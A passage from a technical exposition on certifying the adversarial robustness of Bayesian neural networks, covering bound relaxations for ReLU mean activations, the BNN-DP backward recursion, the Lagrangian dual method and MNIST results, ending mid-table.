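The true range of the mean activation is [0.083, 1.083], and the certified range is [−0.101, 1.083]. The certified upper bound is exact. The lower bound is 0.184 too low because of relaxation loss, and it is negative, although an average of ReLU outputs cannot be. The remaining 1.000 of the certified range's width is real variation in the mean activation.

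The loss falls quickly as T shrinks. For x in [−ε, ε], the true width is ε and the loss is about 0.2ε². At ε = 0.1 the loss is 2% of the true width, compared with 18% at ε = 1. The loss depends on how far the pre-activation's mean can move rather than how far any one input can, and slight changes to each of 784 pixels may together move that mean a long way.

A larger standard deviation also reduces the loss in this example. With no randomness, the mean activation is the ReLU itself, and a line of slope one half through its corner lies 0.5 below the chord. Averaging over the bias rounds off the corner, which reduces the gap to 0.184 at σ = 1 and 0.098 at σ = 2. With a weight box, a larger standard deviation increases the loss, because a wider posterior needs a wider box.

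### The plane above

With n inputs, the counterpart of the chord is an affine function that lies above the mean activation at all 2ⁿ corners of T. Adams and colleagues avoid checking every corner by using the fact that g depends on x only through two numbers, μ(x) and σ(x).

1. Find the smallest and largest values of μ(x) and σ(x) over T. They define a rectangle in the (μ, σ) plane.
2. Fit a plane α + βμ + γσ that is at least as high as g at the rectangle's four corners. Every point in the rectangle is a weighted average of the corners, and by convexity g is at most the same weighted average of its corner values, so the plane lies above g on the whole rectangle.
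3. Replace σ(x), which is not affine in x, with an affine function that is never smaller. Because g increases with σ, γ is not negative, and this replacement can only raise the bound.

Step 3 itself takes two small relaxations. The square root is concave, so it lies below its tangents: for any s₀ > 0,

σ(x) ≤ σ²(x) / (2√s₀) + √s₀ / 2.

The variance σ²(x) is a sum of squares with positive coefficients when the weights are independent, and on an interval [x⁻, x⁺] each square lies below its own chord:

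x² ≤ (x⁻ + x⁺)x − x⁻x⁺.

If the weights entering a unit are correlated, a change of coordinates removes the cross terms first.

For step 2, Adams and colleagues fit the plane through the three largest points on the edge of the region. On a rectangle, this choice can fail at the fourth corner. Let μ range over [−1, 0] and σ over [0.5, 1]. The values of g at the three highest corners are 0.399, 0.199 and 0.083. The plane through them has the value −0.116 at the remaining corner, (−1, 0.5), where g is 0.004, so a bound built on this plane would be unsound. An implementation must check the fourth corner and, if necessary, raise the plane or fit it through a different set of three corners. If μ is never negative in the rectangle, the three highest corners always work.

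If the incoming weight in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the rest is unchanged, the variance is 1 + 0.25x², so σ ranges from 1 to 1.118. The values of g at the corners are 0.083 and 1.083 for σ = 1, and 0.113 and 1.113 for σ = 1.118, and these four points lie on one plane. The chord of x² on [−1, 1] is the constant 1, so with s₀ = 1.25 the affine bound on σ(x) is the constant 1.118. Substituting this into the plane gives the upper bound 0.613 + 0.5x, whose maximum of 1.113 is the true maximum. The lower bound is still the tangent at 0, so the certified range is [−0.101, 1.113], while the true range is [0.113, 1.113].

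### Putting the units together

To bound m(x) from below, we replace each unit's mean activation with its tangent if cᵢ is positive and with its plane if cᵢ is negative. For the upper bound, we do the reverse. Both sums are affine in x, so their extremes over T are easy to find.

Affine bounds take more computation than separate ranges for each unit, but they can give a tighter result because they are summed across units before the search over inputs. Suppose two units have pre-activation means x and −x, with x in [−1, 1], and both have standard deviation 1 and output weights with mean 1. The expected output is g(x, 1) + g(−x, 1), which ranges from 0.798 at x = 0 to 1.167 at x = ±1. Adding the two units' separate ranges gives [0.167, 2.167]. With affine bounds, the tangents at 0 have slopes 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel to give a lower bound of 0.798. The slopes of the two chords also cancel,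 giving an upper bound of 1.167, so both bounds are exact.

The bound depends on the choice of tangent point. For a single unit, a tangent at x = −1 would have removed the loss entirely, since the lowest value is there. But if each of the two units uses a tangent at its own lowest point, the sum is only 0.484. Using the same point for both units gives a better bound. When every output weight has a non-negative mean, m is convex, and the tangents at its lowest point in T add up to a lower bound of exactly A. An ordinary downhill search finds that point, and stopping the search early makes the bound looser but still valid.

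Output weights of mixed sign are harder to bound tightly. If both units have pre-activation mean x and the output weights have means 1 and −1, the two mean activations cancel at every input, so the true range is the single number 0. The certified range is [−0.184, 0.184], and all of its width is relaxation loss, because the bound subtracts a tangent from a chord at one end and a chord from a tangent at the other.

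In the two-weight network, the pre-activation w₁x has mean x and standard deviation x, so the mean activation is g(x, x) = 1.083x. The output weight has mean 1, so the expected output is also 1.083x. This function is a straight line, so its tangent and chord coincide with it. For the original Gaussian posterior, the certified range is therefore [1.08, 2.17], which is also the true range.

### Why the recursion runs backwards

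Moment matching instead starts at the input and carries the mean and variance of the activations forward. At each layer, it treats the pre-activations as Gaussian and computes the mean and variance after the activation function. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive exact formulas for the step through one layer. The resulting mean and variance are exact for any network with one hidden layer but approximate for deeper networks, because activations are no longer Gaussian after a non-linear function.

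Kuang and Lin give an example of how large the error from moment matching can be. A standard Gaussian input passes through a step function that returns 0 or 2, each with probability one half. The next unit returns α if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its output is always 0. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, so the computed mean is 0.023α. This error grows without limit as α grows, and the calculation gives no indication of it.

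BNN-DP avoids the Gaussian assumption. Vₖ₋₁(z) holds z fixed, so only one layer's weights are random in the next pre-activation, which makes it exactly Gaussian. But BNN-DP has to bound Vₖ as a function of all possible activations, while moment matching needs only two summary statistics.

Forward methods are useful when an estimate is enough. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) propagates means and variances through image and image–text models with up to 228 million parameters, using roughly two to three times the computation of one ordinary prediction. It fits scaling factors on held-out data to compensate for the errors that build up with depth. This improves the uncertainty estimates but gives no proven bound on the distance between the estimate and m(x).

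A forward method can also have a guarantee. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) approximates the output distribution at an input with a mixture of Gaussians and bounds the error in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The means of two distributions cannot differ by more than this distance, so the error bound also gives an interval for m(x) at that input. Certifying robustness would still require an argument that covers every input in T.

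### Other activation functions

The method relied on the ReLU being convex and having a closed-form mean under a Gaussian. Many activation functions lack one or both properties. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), has no closed-form Gaussian mean, as Wright and colleagues note. Wieczorek and colleagues use a standard approximation that replaces the sigmoid with a rescaled Φ. This approximation is close, but it may be above or below the true value, so it is not a bound. GELU, the function uΦ(u), has a closed-form Gaussian mean, but it curves downwards when |u| exceeds about 1.41, so a tangent is not always a lower bound.

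Adams and colleagues extend BNN-DP by enclosing the activation function between two piecewise-linear functions. Averaging preserves inequalities, so the averages of these two functions enclose the activation function's average. They construct the two functions using the method in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patanè and colleagues, 2022), which divides the range of a pre-activation into short intervals and draws one line above the activation function and one below it in each interval.

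This works with g because any continuous piecewise-linear function is a straight line plus a sum of shifted ReLUs. For instance, the function that equals u between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range is ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1, so its mean is g(μ + 1, σ) − g(μ − 1, σ) − 1. Terms with a minus sign are concave, so the tangent bounds them from above and the plane bounds them from below.

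The enclosing functions loosen the bound further, by at most the largest gap between them. As a crude example, GELU is never above ReLU and never more than 0.17 below it, so its mean lies between g(μ, σ) − 0.17 and g(μ, σ). Using more pieces narrows the gap. A Gaussian pre-activation is unbounded, so the outermost pieces must stay valid out to infinity. This is possible for the sigmoid, tanh and GELU, but not for u², which eventually rises above every straight line.

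### Finite ensembles

The layer-by-layer average does not apply directly to a finite list of networks, whether they were sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or drawn from a Gaussian posterior. The layers in such a list are not independent, because each network's first layer occurs only with that same network's second layer. Averaging each layer separately would mix layers from different networks.

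For ensembles, Adams and colleagues instead relax the average of the individual networks. Each network has fixed weights, so ordinary linear bound propagation gives two affine functions of x that enclose its output. The average of the lower functions is a lower bound on m, and the average of the upper functions is an upper bound. The computation grows in proportion to the number of networks.

Averaging the affine bounds before minimizing can give a much tighter bound than the weight-box formula with each box shrunk to a point, which minimizes each network separately. Suppose two equally likely networks output x and −x on [−1, 1]. Both have minimum −1, so the weight-box formula gives L = −1. The affine bounds are x and −x, so averaging them gives a lower bound of 0, which equals the expected output.

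Dropout falls between the two cases. It switches units off at random, independently from layer to layer, so the theorem on value functions holds for the average over all masks, where a mask is one choice of which units to switch off. But for a fixed input, a pre-activation is a sum of n terms that are each present or absent, so it can take up to 2ⁿ values. It is therefore not Gaussian, and the formula for g does not apply. A list of masks fixed in advance defines an ensemble, and the bounds apply exactly to that ensemble, but they do not cover a program that draws new masks for every prediction.

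## What more do deep networks and classifiers require?

With one hidden layer and a regression output, BNN-DP needs affine bounds only on T, a bounded box. With a second hidden layer, it must bound V₁ over the first layer's activations, which are unbounded. A classifier likewise applies the softmax to unbounded logits. In both cases, BNN-DP divides the space of activations or logits into cells and bounds the function separately in each cell.

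### Why one affine bound fails

The problem is clearest for the softmax, whose class probabilities lie between 0 and 1 for all logits. A non-constant affine function falls to minus infinity in one direction and rises to plus infinity in the opposite direction, so it cannot stay above or below a class probability everywhere. A single pair of affine bounds over all logits must therefore be constant, and the best such pair, 0 and 1, gives no information about the probability.

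For a ReLU layer, the bound exists but is loose. Suppose a second-layer unit has a pre-activation with mean z − 5 and standard deviation 1, where z ≥ 0 is an activation from the first layer. Its mean activation is g(z − 5, 1), which is close to 0 for small z and close to z − 5 for large z. An affine upper bound for all z ≥ 0 must have a slope of at least 1 and a value of at least 0 at z = 0, so the lowest such bound is approximately z. At z = 5 this bound is 5, while the mean activation is 0.399.

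The bound remains loose after averaging. Let z = ReLU(u), where u has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 at some input. The bounding line z averages 3.00, while the true average of g(z − 5, 1) is about 0.050. Values of z far above 5 determine the slope of the bound, even though they almost never occur here.

### Main box, cells and remainder

For each hidden layer, Adams and colleagues choose a main box, with one interval per unit, that contains the vector of pre-activations with probability at least 1 − ε. They can split this box into smaller cells. Everything outside the box is the unbounded remainder. A forward pass through the network sets up these regions. The backward recursion then computes one pair of affine bounds on the value function for each region, and finally one pair on T.

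Suppose that in cell j the value function Vₖ is at most bⱼ + Aⱼ·z. Splitting the average over the next layer's pre-activations u by cell gives

Vₖ₋₁(z) ≤ Σⱼ ( bⱼ P(u in cell j) + Aⱼ · E[ReLU(u) 1(u in cell j)] ),

where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The lower bound has the same form. We therefore need the probability of each cell and the share of the mean activation that comes from it, called the truncated mean here.

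Splitting every unit's interval in two would produce 2ⁿ cells for n units. Adams and colleagues report that two regions per hidden layer, the main box and the remainder, were enough to certify robustness in almost all their experiments.

### The probability of a cell

For a fixed z, the units of the next layer have independent Gaussian pre-activations. The probability of a cell is therefore the same kind of product as for a weight box, but with one factor per unit instead of one per weight. A layer of 64 units fed by 64 others has 64 factors instead of 4,160.

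The means and standard deviations depend on z, so the method needs the smallest and largest probability as z varies over a region of the previous layer. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, solved this problem for Gaussian processes, models whose outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Given a range for the mean and a range for the variance, the probability of [a, b] is largest when the mean is as close as possible to the midpoint of the interval. If that mean lies inside the interval, the smallest variance is best. If it lies outside, the best variance is the permitted value closest to

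((μ − a)² − (μ − b)²) / (2 ln((μ − a)/(μ − b))).

For the interval [2, 3] and mean 0, this formula gives a standard deviation of 2.48 and a probability of 0.097. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability is only 0.021 because the Gaussian rarely reaches the interval. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 0.039 because the Gaussian spreads too widely. The smallest probability occurs at the mean farthest from the interval's midpoint, with the variance at one end of its range.

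### The truncated mean

Take a single unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let M(a) be the part of E[u] that comes from values above a threshold a. Repeating the integral that gave g, but starting at a instead of 0, we get

M(a) = E[u 1(u ≥ a)] = μ Φ((μ − a)/σ) + σ φ((μ − a)/σ).

The interval [a, b] contributes M(a) − M(b). ReLU removes negative values, so we replace both ends by a⁺ = max(a, 0) and b⁺ = max(b, 0):

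E[ReLU(u) 1(a ≤ u ≤ b)] = M(a⁺) − M(b⁺).

To reuse the tangent and plane bounds on g, write u as (u − a) + a. This gives M(a) = g(μ − a, σ) + a P(u ≥ a), and the truncated mean becomes

g(μ − a⁺, σ) − g(μ − b⁺, σ) + a⁺ P(u ≥ a⁺) − b⁺ P(u ≥ b⁺).

Proposition 4 of the BNN-DP paper is meant to be this identity, but it is printed with two errors. It adds the edge to the pre-activation instead of subtracting it, and it uses the lower edge in both expectations, so the expectations cancel. The proof in the appendix correctly uses the upper edge in the second expectation but keeps the wrong sign. Both the preprint and the ICML proceedings version have these errors.

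A numerical example confirms the correction. With μ = σ = 1 and the interval [1, 2], the unit falls in the interval with probability 0.341, so the truncated mean must lie between 0.341 and 0.683. The corrected formula gives 0.498. The proposition as printed gives 0.183 and the formula in its proof gives −0.809, both outside this range.

The printed result also leaves out a factor when a cell restricts several units. Unit i contributes to the cell only when all the other units are in their intervals too, so its truncated mean must be multiplied by the probability that they are. Without this factor, if two units' ranges are each cut in half, the contributions of the four resulting cells add up to twice the true mean.

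### The tail

The remainder has no upper edge, so its contribution involves M(a⁺) alone. For this, Proposition 5 gives the upper bound

½ max(μ, 0) + σ/√(2π).

With mean 3, variance 1 and threshold 0, the true value is 3.00 and the bound is 1.90. The mistake arises because the proof applies ReLU to (a − μ)/σ instead of to a.

We can see exactly when the printed bound fails. For a non-negative mean, it equals M(μ), the value with the threshold at the mean. Lowering the threshold from there to any other non-negative value adds only positive contributions, so M rises above the bound. The bound therefore fails whenever a⁺ is below μ, and holds whenever a⁺ is at or above μ. The correct statement for every threshold is

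0 ≤ M(a⁺) ≤ max(μ, 0) + σ/√(2π),

because Φ never exceeds 1 and φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). The printed lower bound, ½ min(μ, 0), is valid, but zero is better.

Neither upper bound depends on how far out the threshold is. For mean 3, variance 1 and threshold 6, M(6) is 0.0085, while the printed bound is 1.90, more than 200 times too large. Using M itself is better. When the threshold is non-negative and above every possible mean, M increases with both μ and σ, so evaluating it at the largest mean and the largest standard deviation bounds the tail for all z in a region.

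With several units, the remainder also includes cases where unit i is inside its interval but some other unit is outside its own. The total contribution of unit i to the remainder is g(μᵢ, σᵢ) minus its contribution from the main box, which includes the factor for the other units.

In the earlier example, the first-layer pre-activation has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so a main box of 3 standard deviations is [0, 6]. On this box, the chord of g(z − 5, 1) replaces the line z. The chord's slope is 0.181 and the truncated mean is 2.992, so the box contributes 0.540. Outside the box we keep the line z, which contributes 0.0085. The upper bound falls from 3.00 to 0.55. Splitting the box into six cells of width 1 lowers it to 0.066, close to the true value of 0.050. If we had used the printed tail bound of 1.90 instead of 0.0085, the bound with a single box would have been 2.44.

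Because these tail contributions are finite, BNN-DP can bound a regression output under the full Gaussian posterior, where the weight-box formula gave an infinite range. The value function of a ReLU network grows at most in proportion to the activations, so the remainder has an affine bound, and the small tail mean keeps the effect of that bound small.

### Placing the main box

To cover 1 − ε of the probability with n independent units, it is enough for each unit to stay in its interval with probability η = (1 − ε)^(1/n). For a fixed z, the interval μ(z) ± qσ(z) achieves this when Φ(q) = (1 + η)/2. With ε = 0.01, q is 2.58 for one unit, 3.78 for 64 units and 4.27 for 512, so a wider layer needs only slightly longer intervals.

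The box must work for every z in the region Z, so its edges are

lower edge = min over Z of (μ(z) − qσ(z)), upper edge = max over Z of (μ(z) + qσ(z)).

Proposition 7 swaps these in both versions, using the maximum for the lower edge and the minimum for the upper. That gives the intersection of the intervals instead of an interval containing them all. If μ(z) ranges from 0 to 4, with σ = 1 and q = 3, the correct interval is [−3, 7] and the printed one is [1, 3]. At μ = 0, the printed interval contains 0.157 of the probability instead of the intended 0.997. If the mean ranged over more than 6, the printed lower edge would be above the upper edge.

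Adams and colleagues add that both edges come from convex minimisation, which gradient descent solves efficiently, but this is true only of the edges as printed. The correct upper edge is the maximum of a convex function, which lies at a corner of Z, and there may be too many corners to check. A simple, safe upper edge is the largest mean plus q times the largest standard deviation. When the weights are independent, both are easy to find, and the resulting box is at worst somewhat too large.

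A badly placed box may loosen the final bound but need not make it unsound, because the backward pass recomputes the probability of each region and any valid partition gives a valid bound. Errors in the truncated mean or the tail are more serious because they enter the bound directly. The code for BNN-DP is public, so readers can check whether the experiments used the printed formulas or correct ones.

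### Softmax on cells

For a classifier, BNN-DP also partitions the logits. In each cell it takes the smallest and largest softmax probability of the class, multiplies each by the cell's probability, and sums each product over the cells. In the remainder, it uses 0 and 1 as the extremes. This is the weight-box argument applied to logits, with the same rule for the softmax extremes over a box.

With two classes, the probability of class 1 depends only on the difference D between the two logits and equals s(D) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ). Suppose D is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The true expected probability is about 0.845. Cutting the interval from −1 to 5, which is 3 standard deviations either way, gives these bounds:

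| Cells | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

With one cell, the lower bound treats almost every network as if its logit difference were −1, so it cannot certify class 1, but with six cells it does so easily. The remainder has probability 0.0027 and has little effect on the bound.

These figures are for a single input. When the input varies, so do the cell probabilities, and bounding each one separately makes the bound looser still. If the mean of D ranges from 1.5 to 2.5, the smallest probabilities of the six cells add up to only 0.62, because the cells on the left are least likely at mean 2.5 and those on the right at mean 1.5. The lower bound falls to 0.49, while the true minimum is about 0.78. The bounds in Blaas and colleagues and in BNN-DP both have this form.

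For two classes, we can avoid most of this loss by rearranging the sum. The lower bound on s(D) is a step function that increases at each cell edge. Its average is the sum of the step heights, each multiplied by the probability that D is above that edge. All these probabilities are smallest at the same mean, 1.5, and the bound rises to 0.69.

Curves can also replace the constants. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on the softmax over a box. For two classes, their tightest lower bound is an exponential curve through the softmax's values at the two ends of the interval. They designed it for convex solvers, but an exponential also has a closed-form average under a Gaussian. Averaging the curve over the single cell [−1, 5] gives a lower bound of 0.53, compared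 with 0.27 from the constant. With more than two classes, their lower bounds divide an exponential by a sum of other terms, so this closed form is no longer available.

### More classes, more cells

Using the difference D reduced two logits to one dimension. With C classes, a box has one dimension per logit, as in the multi-class method of *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021), so cutting each logit's interval into r pieces produces r^C cells. Six pieces per logit give 36 cells for two separate logits and 60,466,176 for ten. Even two pieces per logit give 1,024 cells for ten classes.

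Working with logit differences from one chosen class would save only one dimension. The differences would also be correlated, because they all share that class's logit, so the probability of a cell would no longer be a simple product.

### A shortcut test on the logits

With only a main box and a remainder, Corollary 6.1 of Adams and colleagues gives a quick test. Let i be the predicted class and j a rival. Let each logit l lie in [ζₗ⁻, ζₗ⁺] in the main box, and let the box have probability at least p for every input in T. The rival's expected probability cannot exceed that of class i if

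exp(ζⱼ⁺) − exp(ζᵢ⁻) + (1/p − 1) Σₗ exp(ζₗ⁺) ≤ 0.

The proof starts from the worst case outside the box, where the rival may lead by as much as 1. This adds at most 1 − p to the expected difference between the two probabilities. To compensate, class i must lead by at least (1 − p)/p everywhere in the box. Its lead is

(exp(ζᵢ) − exp(ζⱼ)) / Σₗ exp(ζₗ).

The numerator is at least exp(ζᵢ⁻) − exp(ζⱼ⁺), and the denominator is at most the sum in the test, so the stated condition is sufficient. If p = 1, the last term vanishes and the test only checks that the lowest logit of class i is at least the highest logit of class j, as it would for a network with fixed weights.

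The test is correct but stricter than necessary, because it uses the lowest value of class i's logit in the numerator and its highest value in the denominator. Adams and colleagues accept this because they think the exact worst case can be found only by exhaustive enumeration. Over a box, however, class i's lead is smallest when ζᵢ is at its lowest value and all other logits are at their highest. This is because the lead grows with ζᵢ, shrinks as the rival's logit grows and, as long as class i is ahead, shrinks as any other logit grows. Replacing exp(ζᵢ⁺) with exp(ζᵢ⁻) inside the sum therefore gives a sharper test.

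For example, suppose the logit of class 1 lies in [2, 4] and that of class 2 in [−1, 1]. The published test certifies class 1 only if the box has probability at least 0.925, while the sharper test needs 0.684. We must repeat either test for each rival class, so ten classes require nine comparisons instead of millions of cells.

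## How does the Lagrangian dual method bound the same quantity?

BNN-DP needs functions that lie entirely above or below the value function in each region. Berrada and colleagues' functional Lagrangian method starts from a trial function for each layer that may cross the value function anywhere. It then solves one maximisation per layer to find how much it must add to get a sound bound.

For a classifier, the method takes the predicted class i and a rival j and tries to prove that

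E[ softmaxⱼ − softmaxᵢ ] ≤ 0 for every x in T.

A certificate requires this proof for every rival. (The paper prints the two classes in the opposite order, which would require the rival to win if i is the correct class.) Let c be the function of the logits that we average, here the difference between the two probabilities. Setting c to the probability of one class instead gives a bound on B, and setting it to the negative of that probability gives a bound on A.

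### Layers as constraints

In the network with two hidden layers, let u₁ and u₂ be the pre-activations of the hidden layers and u₃ the logits. Random weights give each uₖ a distribution pₖ, and each layer determines the next distribution from the one before:

pₖ₊₁(v) = ∫ πₖ(v | u) pₖ(u) du for every v,

where πₖ(v | u) is the density of the next layer's pre-activation v when the current one is u. Maximising E[c(u₃)] over T subject to these constraints is the original problem, and it is just as hard.

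Lagrangian duality removes the constraints and adds a penalty for breaking each one, equal to the violation times a number called a multiplier. If all the constraints hold, the penalties are zero. The search without constraints therefore still includes every valid solution at its original value, so its maximum cannot be lower. Here each layer has one constraint for every vector v, so it needs one multiplier for every v, which is a function λₖ₊₁(v). Its penalty is

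E[ λₖ₊₁(uₖ₊₁) ] computed from pₖ and the layer's weights, minus E[ λₖ₊₁(uₖ₊₁) ] computed from pₖ₊₁.

After we collect the terms that contain each pₖ, the problem splits into separate maximisations. Each is linear in its distribution, so the best choice puts all the probability on a single point. The result is the dual bound

D = max over x in T of E[λ₁(u₁) | x]
 + max over u₁ of ( E[λ₂(u₂) | u₁] − λ₁(u₁) )
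 + max over u₂ of ( E[λ₃(u₃) | u₂] − λ₂(u₂) )
 + max over u₃ of ( c(u₃) − λ₃(u₃) ).

The last three maximisations run over boxes that must contain every pre-activation or logit the network can produce from inputs in T.

We can also prove directly that D is valid. Fix x in T, let the network run with random weights, and write

c(u₃) = λ₁(u₁) + [λ₂(u₂) − λ₁(u₁)] + [λ₃(u₃) − λ₂(u₂)] + [c(u₃) − λ₃(u₃)].

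The multipliers cancel, so this holds for any choice of them. If we average both sides, each term on the right is at most the corresponding maximum in D, so E[c(u₃)] ≤ D. The proof, like BNN-DP, requires the weights of different layers to be independent.

*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) derived a Lagrangian dual for the probability that a random network's output satisfies a linear condition, and tightened the resulting bound by gradient descent. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada et al.) later extended the approach to expectations, such as the expected softmax, and to random noise on the input.

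### Value functions as multipliers

Suppose we set λ₃ = c, define λ₂(u) as the average of λ₃(u₃) given u₂ = u, and define λ₁ from λ₂ in the same way. The last three maxima in D are then zero, and the first is the largest value of E[c(u₃)] over T, so the bound is exact. These multipliers are the value functions of BNN-DP, written in terms of pre-activations instead of activations.

Other multipliers give an approximate version of the same backward recursion. Let e₃ be the last maximum in D and e₂ the one before it. Then c is at most λ₃ + e₃ everywhere on the box of logits. Averaging over the last layer's weights shows that the value function at u₂ is at most E[λ₃(u₃) | u₂] + e₃, which is at most λ₂(u₂) + e₂ + e₃. The dual method therefore bounds each value function by its multiplier plus a constant. If every multiplier is within δ of its value function throughout its box, D exceeds the true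 maximum by at most 2δ times the number of multipliers.

Computing the exact multipliers is as hard as solving the original problem, so in practice the user restricts them to a simple family, which loosens the bound. The bound also loosens when a layer's maximisation is too hard to solve exactly and the method uses an upper bound on it instead.

### Linear, quadratic and exponential multipliers

Berrada and colleagues give formulas for multipliers that combine linear, quadratic and exponential terms. The average of a linear term depends only on the weights' means, while the average of a quadratic term also depends on their variances. The average of an exponential term depends on the moment generating function, E[exp(tw)], which has a closed form for Gaussian weights and for dropout.

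All of their BNN experiments use linear multipliers, λₖ(u) = θₖ·u. Apart from a constant, the problem for a hidden layer is then

Σᵢ max over z in [lᵢ, hᵢ] of ( dᵢ ReLU(z) − θₖ,ᵢ z ),

where dᵢ combines the mean outgoing weights of unit i with the next multiplier, and [lᵢ, hᵢ] is the interval for that unit's pre-activation. Each unit has its own one-dimensional problem. Its function consists of two straight pieces, so the maximum is at lᵢ, at hᵢ or at 0. The input problem is affine in x and has its maximum at a corner of T.

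The two-weight network, w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) with x in [1, 2], shows what this achieves. If we cut both weights at 3 standard deviations, u = w₁x lies in [−4, 8]. With λ₁(u) = θu, and θ between 0 and 1, the upper bound is

2θ + max(4θ, 8 − 8θ).

The upper bound is smallest at θ = 2/3, where it equals 4. The corresponding lower bound is 1, at θ = 1. The certified range is therefore [1, 4]. A single weight box gives [−4, 20], and the true range for the truncated weights is about [1.08, 2.16].

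Quadratic multipliers can give a tighter bound. With λ₁(u) = 0.5u + 0.09u², the hidden-layer maximum is 0.69 and the input maximum is 1.72, so the upper bound falls to 2.41. This bound also holds for the full Gaussian posterior, whose true maximum is 2.17, because the quadratic term keeps the hidden-layer maximum finite over all real u. With many units, however, a quadratic multiplier generally produces products of different activations, and the problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each unit. Berrada and colleagues show that for fixed weights, relaxing this problem to a semidefinite program (a convex problem over matrices) reproduces an existing verification method.

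One of their experiments measures the benefit of a richer family of multipliers, though on a network with fixed weights and random noise on the input. The task was to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and the score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is 100% for perfect separation. With linear multipliers, the guaranteed AUC was 5.6%. Adding an exponential term at the first layer raised the guarantee to 23.2%.

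The paper's worked example gives 0.37 as an upper bound on E[exp(−X₁)], but the true value is about 0.61. Here X₁ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. The calculation uses 1 as the mean of X₁, but truncation lowers the mean to 0.54. With the correct mean, a linear multiplier gives a valid bound of 0.66. The BNN experiments avoid this error because they truncate each weight symmetrically, which leaves its mean unchanged.

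### The softmax problem

For the logits, the method has to maximise a·softmax(u) − θ₃·u over a box, where a is 1 for the rival class, −1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. This function is not concave, so a local search can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. At the global maximum, each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them, so Berrada and colleagues try all 3ᶜ combinations for C classes. Ten classes give 59,049 combinations, and they report that trying them all takes on the order of milliseconds on a cluster of processors.

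In each combination, some logits are fixed at their limits and the rest are free. Let κ be the value of a·softmax(u), and r the value it would have if only the fixed logits counted. Setting the derivatives for the free logits to zero leads to

κ − r = Σ (aᵢ − r) θ₃,ᵢ / (aᵢ − κ),

with the sum over the free logits. This is a polynomial equation in κ, so a program can find all its solutions. The paper prints aᵢ(1 − r) instead of aᵢ − r, which is correct only for aᵢ = 1 or r = 0. For instance, take two classes with a = (1, 0), fix the first logit and set θ₃ for the second to −0.2. The derivative is zero when the second class has probability 0.276 or 0.724, but the printed equation gives 0.2. An implementation that missed the highest peak would return a bound that is too low and therefore unsound. The code is public in *jax_verify*, a library of neural network verification methods, so readers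 can check which equation it uses.

The program improves the multipliers by gradient descent. With linear multipliers, D is a convex function of their coefficients, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. During the descent, a rough solution to each layer's problem is enough. The final evaluation must use each layer's exact maximum or an upper bound on it, because a search that misses the maximum makes D too small.

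### Results on MNIST

Berrada and colleagues tested the dual method on BNNs that Wicker and colleagues had trained on MNIST, after truncating each Gaussian weight at 3 standard deviations. The baseline, linear bound propagation over the resulting weight box, also supplied the activation intervals for the dual method. For a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and a radius (the largest change allowed per pixel) of 0.025, the baseline certified 60.2% of the first 500 test images and the dual method certified 74.6%. The table gives the percentages of the same 500 images certified for all six networks.

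| Hidden layers × units | Radius | Baseline | Dual, linear intervals | Dual, interval arithmetic | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 82.6 |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 66.2 | 76.4 | 64.6 | 82.6 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 82.8 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 57.0 | 70.0 | 36.9 | 79.4 |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 19.6 | 74.8 |

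The dual method improved on the baseline for every network, but it added more than 500 seconds to the baseline's running time of 16 or 17 seconds. For the 2 × 512 network, its result was within 2 percentage points of the accuracy under attack. For the 2 × 1024 network, the gap was 32 points, and the dual method certified only 3 points more than the baseline.

### Dependence on the activation intervals

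Berrada and colleagues say the intervals for the activations are one of two things that limit the method. In the table, computing these intervals with interval arithmetic instead of linear propagation, with nothing else changed, lowered the dual method's result for the 1 × 512 network from 74.6% to 57.0%, which is below the linear baseline.

Adams and colleagues attribute the looseness of the dual method to its use of the worst combination of weights at each layer. With linear multipliers, this is true only indirectly, because the layer problems use mean weights and the extreme weights only determine the intervals over which the maximisations run. In the two-weight network, cutting the weights at n standard deviations gives an upper bound of n + 1 with a linear multiplier. Moving the cut from 3 to 5 standard deviations therefore raises the bound from 4 to 6, although the expected output hardly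 changes.

### What truncation leaves out

The method is also limited to weights with bounded support, meaning weights that cannot leave some finite interval. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so the experiments truncate them. Berrada and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for the layer outputs to be bounded with high probability. A cut at 3 standard deviations does not give intervals that contain all the weights with high probability.

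As in the weight-box formula, a margin of 3 standard deviations gives a factor of 0.9973 per weight, so a cut there keeps 0.9973ⁿ of the posterior for n independent weights. A network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of 48 units has 2,497 weights and biases, so the truncated region holds about 0.0012 of its posterior probability. This agrees with the figure of 0.1% that Adams and colleagues give for two hidden layers of 48 units. The MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 units has 407,050 weights and biases, and far less of its posterior remains:

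| Cut (standard deviations) | Mass kept, 2,497 weights | Mass kept, 407,050 weights |
|---|---|---|
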